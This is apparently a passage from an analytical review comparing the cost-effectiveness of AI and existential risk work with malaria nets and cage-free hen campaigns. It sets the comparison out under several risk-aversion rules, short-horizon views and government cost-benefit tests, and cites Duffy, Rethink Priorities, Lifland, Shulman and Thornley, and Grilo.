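The first column is in DALYs averted. The other columns use units weighted for risk, so figures can only be compared within a column. "Below 0" means worse than doing nothing.

| Project | Expected value | Difference-making risk aversion | Weighted linear utility | Strong ambiguity aversion | Outcome risk aversion | Outcome risk and ambiguity aversion |
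|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier existential risk project, long effects | 100,000 | Below 0 | Below 0 | Below 0 | 20,000 | Below 0 |
| Safer existential risk project, long effects | 40,000 | Below 0 | Below 0 | 25,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Riskier existential risk project, short effects | 1,600 | Below 0 | Below 0 | Below 0 | 200 | Below 0 |
| Safer existential risk project, short effects | 600 | Below 0 | Below 0 | 300 | 80 | 40 |
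| Shrimp, less ammonia | 1,500 | 130 | 160 | 60 | 500 | 80 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 1,300 | 600 | 400 | 600 | 1,300 | 600 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 20 | 16 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 16 |

If the existential risk projects' effects last for tens of thousands of years, the projects are between 5 and about 100 times better than the next best option, both in expected value and under outcome risk aversion. If the effects last only for centuries, the projects' expected value is similar to that of cage-free campaigns and at least thirty times that of the Against Malaria Foundation.

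Outcome risk aversion reduces the lead of existential risk work over cage-free campaigns. The riskier existential risk project with long-lasting effects has nearly 80 times the expected value of the campaigns, but is only about 15 times better under outcome risk aversion. Duffy explains that hens are probably already suffering on a huge scale, so someone who wants to avoid the worst states of the world has a strong reason to help them too.

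Difference-making risk aversion changes the ranking completely. Someone who maximises expected value would give up saving 10 people for certain in return for a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000. Duffy finds that a donor who would insist on a 3 percent chance should reject all the existential risk projects. Slighter aversion is enough to make the riskier project worse than nothing, while the safer one is still better than nothing at low levels of aversion. Her table uses a donor who would insist on 5 percent, a level she chose partly by intuition and partly from a Twitter poll. The squared rule in the last section would require 10 percent.

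The chance of backfiring explains much of this. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a smaller chance, q, of causing an equally bad one. The function r(p) = p^1.3 roughly describes the donor who insists on 3 percent. It reduces the weight on success from 10⁻⁶ to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, but raises the weight on harm from q to about 1.3q. The project is better than nothing only if success is more than about 80 times as likely as harm.

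The size of the catastrophe cancels out of that comparison, so a longer future can't turn the project's negative score positive. In Duffy's results, when the effects last about a hundred times longer, the riskier project's negative score gets about a hundred times worse.

In the table, global health beats only projects that score below zero, and cage-free campaigns beat it under every rule shown. The cage-free result depends on how much hens matter. Duffy assumes they are 75 to 95 percent likely to be sentient and, if they are, that the range of their welfare averages 29 percent of a human's. If that range were only 1 to 4 percent of a human's, she expects the campaigns would still probably beat the Against Malaria Foundation, but by less than a factor of ten. The shrimp figures are weaker evidence, because she doesn't know what an ammonia programme would cost or whether it would work.

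Health projects can be risky too. The road safety campaign has about a 24 percent chance of succeeding and roughly the same expected value as the Against Malaria Foundation, but low to moderate difference-making risk aversion cuts its relative value by at least half. All of Duffy's results apply to small, one-off donations. She doesn't model how returns diminish as a field gets more money, and many of her inputs are guesses.

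### What carries over to AI

Duffy's projects represent existential risk work in general, so the figure of 100,000 DALYs per $1,000 is not an estimate for AI. But AI projects with the same features should follow the same pattern. Their expected value will depend heavily on how long their effects last, and donors who are averse to doing harm or wasting money will count a real chance of backfiring heavily against them. Alignment research that might speed up dangerous capabilities resembles her riskier project, while work whose worst likely result is that nobody uses it resembles the safer one.

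The 2023 calculator includes AI projects, but their inputs are weak. In the small project, success lowers existential risk by between 1 and 55 in a million. The largest project spends at least $8 billion for a 3 percent chance of success. One commenter thought $8 billion should buy better odds. A team member replied that the technical problem may be too hard for money to solve, or so easy that the money isn't needed, and that persuading developers to adopt a solution could be just as hard.

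Another reader noticed that the default project against natural disasters was about as cost-effective as the AI projects, although the risk of extinction from natural disasters is far lower. The team replied that much of that project's value comes from preventing smaller disasters, and advised people to put very little trust in any of the defaults. The staff had meant to supply authoritative figures but couldn't agree on them.

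These inputs also date from 2023. Researchers' estimates of the risk have risen since then, but that would at most double the value of the work. The amount of good a given sum does may have changed by more, in either direction. AI systems can now do some of the safety research, but faster progress leaves less time for the results to matter.

More importantly, neither model includes lock-in. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence* (JKM, 2023), a review of the series both models belong to, suggests that some work could move the world from one permanent state to a better one, for example by influencing which country develops AGI first or ensuring that the first sentient AI systems have good lives. The review calls these ideas very speculative and notes that moving to a better state would achieve little if extinction followed anyway.

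The calculator would not count that kind of benefit. If a project turned what would have been a permanent dictatorship into a free society of the same size, the model would record no effect, because humanity avoids extinction in both cases. A user can represent a safer future by setting a very low risk of extinction after this century, but that lower risk applies whether or not the project succeeds. The setting therefore captures a time of perils in which survival is all that matters, but leaves out the possibility that the project itself makes later centuries safer, as successful alignment work might.

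Including lock-in would not necessarily favour AI risk work, because the model also leaves out the harm done if alignment research helps a dictator keep power.

### Choosing among AI projects

Donors who don't know which rule they accept could look for projects that do well under several of them. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, recommends work that is unlikely to make things worse, has well-understood effects, and does some good even if no catastrophe was coming. Her best examples are air filters and protective equipment, which are very unlikely to cause a pandemic and also prevent ordinary illness. Searching for dangerous viruses might do more good, but someone could use the findings to start a pandemic.

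In a part of the talk she describes as speculative, Clatterbuck sorts AI projects the same way. She considers governance and evaluations fairly safe, and a pause in AI development riskier because it might let malicious developers get ahead. Designing new capabilities that let AI systems act on their own could have high expected value but does badly under most kinds of risk aversion.

Her reasons apply better to evaluations than to governance. She says that actions are harder to predict when they involve people who react to one another, and that a law meant to prevent nuclear war might make it more likely. AI laws and treaties have the same problem, since companies may move and rival governments may respond. Evaluations can also do harm, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

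An AI equivalent of the air filter is also hard to find. A tool that stops AI systems from deleting a company's files would be useful even if no catastrophe occurred, but a donor who cares mainly about making a difference would have to compare that benefit with what the same money could do for hens or children at risk of malaria. That comparison would leave out most of the case for AI risk work.

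### The 2026 fund

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses the newest model to divide donations among existing funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the fund gave out more than $700,000 in its first round.

The model behind it estimates each fund's impact in six periods, from the first five years to everything beyond 500 years, and under eight attitudes to risk. Unlike Duffy's study, it also estimates how quickly a fund's returns diminish as it gets more money. It then scores the funds according to 14 worldviews, each combining moral assumptions, such as how much animals matter, with an attitude to risk and a weight for each period. Rethink Priorities assigns a credence to every worldview and uses these credences to divide the money among the funds.

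The weight on the last period can determine a fund's score. Suppose a catastrophic risk fund achieves 100 units of good in the first 500 years and a million afterwards, while a health fund achieves 1,000 units in the first 500 years and nothing later. If the last period has no weight, the health fund scores ten times higher. If it has a weight of one in a thousand, the risk fund scores 1,100, more than the health fund. Rethink Priorities confirmed to a reader that any weight meaningfully above zero has this kind of effect. Its estimates for the risk funds also largely assume a time of perils.

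The fund limits the influence of this number by using several worldviews, some of which give the far future no weight. Suppose a donor has 10 percent credence in a worldview that counts the far future in full and 90 percent in one that ignores it. If each worldview controls a share of the budget equal to its credence, and only the first favours catastrophic risk work, that work gets a tenth of the money. But JKM would rather average the scores that different theories give. If the far-future worldview scores the risk fund a million times higher than the alternatives, averaging gives that fund the whole budget unless its returns diminish very quickly. Splitting the budget prevents a small credence from deciding the whole allocation, but only by assuming that budget shares should match credences. A donor who prefers averaging has no reason to accept the result.

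Critics also question the options for valuing animals in the fund's online quiz, Donor Compass. Users can say that only humans matter, or pick from options in which a shrimp's welfare counts for at least 0.1 percent of a human's. One commenter points out that many people hold views in between. If welfare were proportional to neuron count, for example, a shrimp would count for about a millionth of a human. The team replied that it had simplified the quiz on purpose and that an advanced mode allows other values.

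The fund's split is hard to read as a ranking of AI risk work because its catastrophic risk category also includes pandemics and other dangers. *Cause prio cruxes in 2026* argues that AI no longer fits well into the traditional divisions between causes, so comparing causes may miss important considerations. AI could also change the value of near-term work. For example, a campaign that would take fifteen years to improve conditions for hens is worth less if AI transforms farming in ten, but it could be worth far more if the standards it wins shape later farms. Rethink Priorities says its model partly accounts for how uncertainty about AI affects other causes, which the 2023 calculator did not do.

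## The ranking when only the next few generations count

Some of the Cross-Cause Fund's worldviews ignore the far future. A donor who does the same, counting only people alive now and their near descendants, discards almost all the value in the usual case for AI risk work. Starting from a typical low estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, put the next century's share of what an existential catastrophe would destroy at about one part in 100 million. (At ten billion lives per century, it would be one part in a million.)

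Extinction would still kill everyone alive, though, and *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* argues that this is reason enough to prevent it. That argument hardly depends on persistence, because a person with 40 years left to live would lose less than two of them, on average, to a 20 percent risk per century of some later catastrophe.

### The cost of saving a present life

With 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If that costs $1 billion, each life saved costs $1,250. If the same money lowers the risk by 0.001 points, it saves 80,000 lives at $12,500 each.

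The best health charities fall between these figures. GiveWell (2021, updated in November 2025) estimates that its grants from 2022 to 2024 saved a life for about $3,500 through vitamin A supplements, $4,000 through malaria medicine, $4,500 through incentives for vaccination and $5,500 through malaria nets. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To match that, AI risk work has to lower extinction risk by 0.0025 percentage points (200,000 ÷ 8 billion) per $1 billion. That is 1/4,000 of a 10 percent risk, or 1/160 of a 0.4 percent risk.

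Published guesses lie on both sides of the break-even point. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland uses an old 80,000 Hours estimate that an extra $100 million a year would cut AI risk by 1 percent. He assumes that the spending lasts 30 years and that the risk starts at 10 percent, so $3 billion lowers it by 0.1 percentage points. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* makes the far more pessimistic assumption that spending $1 billion every year would lower total extinction risk this century from 1 percent to 0.99 percent.

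The table converts these guesses, and some from earlier sections, into a cost per present life.

| Estimate | Cut in risk per $1 billion, in percentage points | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, for AI | 0.033 | 2.7 million | $375 |
| Todd | 0.01 | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| Break-even with GiveWell | 0.0025 | 200,000 | $5,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, for AI | 0.001 | 80,000 | $12,500 |
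| *The person-affecting value* | 0.0001 | 8,000 | $125,000 |
| Tarsney's deliberately low figure | 0.000000002 | 0.16 | $6.25 billion |

Even without Tarsney's figure, the highest cost is more than 300 times the lowest. Lifland concludes that, if future people are not counted, AI risk work is as good as the best near-term causes, give or take a factor of ten to a hundred. He thinks ranking it far above them probably requires caring about later generations.

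The two sides of the comparison also rest on very different amounts of work. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* says that more than 70,000 hours of research a year support its recommendations, yet GiveWell still calls its estimates highly uncertain. Lifland's post also cites a proposed fund that would pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of existential risk removed, or $125 to $1,250 per life. A commenter objects that a funder's willingness to pay this much doesn't show that anyone can reduce the risk at that price. The fund's proposer replies that much of the thinking behind the numbers took an afternoon.

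The simple calculation favors AI risk work too much, for three reasons. Some existential catastrophes would leave most people alive under the permanent control of machines, so a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe means a lower risk of 8 billion deaths. Malaria mostly kills children under five, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. And if a catastrophe came in 2090, most people alive today would already have died of something else. A donor who counts only people alive now should therefore give less weight to preventing late catastrophes, but one who also counts the next few generations need not.

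*The person-affecting value* estimates an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved. Malaria nets cost about $180 per year of life saved, using Tarsney's figure of 30 years per life.

### Whether the easy gains are gone

All these figures assume that the next billion dollars does as much good as the last. A commenter on Lifland's post, who had written about the question for 80,000 Hours, guesses that the first billion spent on existential risk was very cost-effective. But the world will probably spend tens of billions over the coming decades, and further donations may do only a tenth or a hundredth as much good per dollar. If they did a tenth as much, Todd's estimate of the cost per life saved would rise from $1,250 to $12,500, and malaria nets would be the better buy.

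Another common assumption is that each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk. If $1 billion would remove 0.01 points today, it would remove only 0.0025 points once the field's total spending had quadrupled. AI risk work would then be no better than GiveWell's charities.

Lifland is not sure that AI safety ever had easy gains to use up, because researchers still disagree about the basics. He is also unsure whether past efforts, apart from building up the field, did more good than harm. If they did not, early funding was not especially cost-effective, but later funding could still be useful once researchers know what works.

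Global health has diminishing returns too. Malaria charities start where the disease is worst, so an extra dollar goes to places where each life costs more to save. In 2025, GiveWell generally considered grants that looked at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, while its average grant was about 16 times as cost-effective. If the same gap held for the cost of saving a life, the weakest grants would save a life for around $10,000, and AI risk work would have to remove only half as much risk to match them as to match the average grant.

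### Duffy's study of the next few generations

Duffy examined this question for Rethink Priorities in *Is x-risk the most cost-effective...* (2023). She counts everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until her grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren would die. She assumes that population and quality of life stay near their present levels or rise slightly, and she gives no weight to animals when valuing extinction prevention.

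She then imagines twelve ways a $100 million project might turn out. They differ in how likely the project is to have any effect, how likely that effect is to be good, how much harm a failure would do, and how much risk a success would remove. Here are five of them, with some of her results for other causes. The last column is again in risk-weighted units.

| Option | Chance of an effect | Chance the effect is good | Expected cut in risk per $1 billion, in points | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Score with slight difference-making risk aversion |
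|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most cautious project | 20% | 55% | 0.002 | 13 | Below 0 |
| Reliable project, small effect | 90% | 90% | 0.016 | 188 | 2 |
| Reliable project, larger effect | 90% | 90% | 0.072 | 844 | Below 0 |
| Unreliable project, very large effect | 20% | 55% | 0.069 | 806 | Below 0 |
| Implausibly good project | 90% | 90% | 5.67 | 67,125 | 10,000 |
| Cage-free campaigns | | | | 1,132 | 800 |
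| Cage-free campaigns, hens count for little | | | | 73 | 50 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | | | | 19 | 20 |

On these figures, a project matches the Against Malaria Foundation if it removes a little under 0.002 points of risk per $1 billion, close to the 0.0025 in the simple calculation. At 0.015 points, it is ten times better. Duffy treats any difference smaller than a factor of ten as a tie because the inputs are rough.

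Cage-free campaigns are much harder to beat. To match them, a project has to reduce risk by about 0.1 percentage points per $1 billion, which is a hundredth of a 10 percent risk. Only the implausible project is more than ten times better than the campaigns. If a hen's range of welfare is 1 to 4 percent of a human's, the requirement falls to about 0.006 percentage points, which several of her plausible projects meet.

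Duffy's figures imply roughly 1.2 trillion years of life saved for each extinction prevented, about what 8 billion people would live in 150 years. That seems high, since an extinction halfway through the period would remove only half as many years, although the total also includes the benefit of preventing smaller disasters. She acknowledges that her assumptions favour existential risk work in other ways. She assumes that every project is good in expectation, that a failure never does more harm than a success would have done good, and that even the cautious projects have a fairly high chance of making some difference.

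In November 2023, she reran the model with a corrected figure for the burden of malaria and found no appreciable change. She also changed how her summary table displays scores.

Under expected value, the reliable project with a small effect is almost ten times better than malaria nets, but with slight difference-making risk aversion it is about ten times worse. Duffy writes that reliable projects can withstand a little of this aversion, but the reliable project with a larger effect scores below zero in her table. Both projects have the same odds of helping and harming, so the negative score may be due to chance in the simulation.

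Risk aversion about the state of the world weakens the case for AI risk work less. At a moderate level of this aversion, the reliable small project scores about 25, compared with 20 for malaria nets and more than 1,000 for cage-free campaigns.

### What an ordinary cost-benefit test allows

Governments use a more lenient standard than GiveWell's donors. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. Their argument doesn't depend on the long-term future.

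They first combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one in the next ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

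They then propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and suppose that these would lower the risk by at least 0.1 points. The value to Americans follows in three steps:

- A cut of 0.1 points lowers each person's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives among 330 million people.
- US agencies put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation uses, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
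- If all the benefits arrive after ten years and the government discounts them at 7 percent a year, they are worth $646 billion today.

The benefit comfortably exceeds the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit, some $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the cut in risk. With that estimate, a higher value per life and a lower discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs.

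The programme passes this test, but malaria nets are still a better buy. A 0.1 percent chance of preventing 5 billion deaths worldwide saves 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. Even a 0.5-point cut in risk would cost $16,000 per life, about three times as much as saving one with nets. Lifland similarly objects that donors should compare AI risk work with the best opportunities anywhere, not with what the US government will pay to save an American.

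The test is also weaker evidence about AI than the headline suggests, because most of the $400 billion would go to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On their most cautious assumptions, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. Per dollar, that is roughly a sixteenth of the risk reduction needed to match GiveWell. A government could therefore have good reason to fund AI safety work that a donor focused on the next few generations should decline.

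They expect such a policy to lower existential risk almost as much as one that gave enormous weight to future generations. The best measures would pass the ordinary test anyway, and each additional one has less risk left to remove. The main exception is refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, since these do little for most people alive today. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each a year for refuges, spending $1.65 billion a year on them would be justified.

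### Animals, and Grilo's critique

Lifland estimates that animal welfare work costs $450 for the equivalent of saving one human life, close to his figure for AI. He calls the estimate especially rough, and it depends on how much moral weight a chicken is given. He assumes that animal charities are about ten times as effective as GiveWell's. One commenter estimates that chicken campaigns are 10,000 times as effective, but gives a chicken twice the moral weight of a human, which the commenter concedes most people would find too high.

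Animal work's lead also depends on counting beings who don't exist yet. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, and farmers introduce cage-free systems with the next flock, so a cage-free campaign would have almost no value to a donor who counts only those alive today. It regains its value if the donor also counts the next few generations.

Counting animal welfare could also change the value of preventing extinction, because factory farming would end if everyone died. A commenter on Duffy's study estimates that the suffering of farmed animals is 4.64 times as large as the happiness of all humans. If that is right and farming doesn't improve, human survival would do more harm than good over the next few generations. Few people would accept this conclusion, and the estimate depends on very uncertain comparisons between species. But a donor who relies on such comparisons to favour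 cage-free campaigns can't consistently leave them out when valuing AI risk work.

Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, argues that donors should use ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis for extinction risk even if the future could be enormous. In his view, preventing near-term extinction makes the worst futures less likely but need not make the best ones noticeably more likely. The probability taken from the worst futures might move to ones that are only slightly better, such as one where the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. He compares this to a pen that goes missing from a desk, which is much more likely to be elsewhere in the house than on another continent. He also knows of no intervention with accurately measured effects on welfare that last more than a few centuries.

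In one reply, a healthy 22-year-old on a desert island can escape only by spending a dangerous week on a raft. If they survive that week, they will probably live for decades. Owen Cotton-Barratt similarly replies that preventing a death during even a short dangerous period adds a lot to someone's life expectancy, unless they would have died moments later anyway.

These replies are convincing for measures that get the world past a danger. The chance of reaching the year 3000 is the chance of surviving this decade multiplied by the chance of surviving from then on, so making this decade safer improves the overall chance unless later survival becomes less likely. Grilo's account fits measures that only postpone a danger. If a pause delays a dangerous AI system by one year and developers learn nothing in the meantime, the main benefit is an extra year of life for 8 billion people.

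If Grilo is right, the case for AI risk work rests mostly on its benefits to the next few generations. Whether it then ranks above animal welfare work depends on how much it costs to reduce the risk and how much moral weight a hen has.

### One donor's chance of success

Leaving out the far future removes the need to guess whether a difference will last a million years, but a donor's own chance of preventing extinction stays just as small. If $1 billion of AI risk work lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, a $1 million grant has a one-in-10-million chance of preventing it, and would save 800 lives in expectation. The same grant to a malaria charity would save about 180 people, with very little risk of saving nobody. A donor who ignores chances below one in a million will choose the malaria charity, even though the AI grant has more than four times the expected value.

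At this price, spending the whole $1 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme has a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200, based on their two estimates. These chances grow with the budget because they aren't reduced by a separate factor for persistence.
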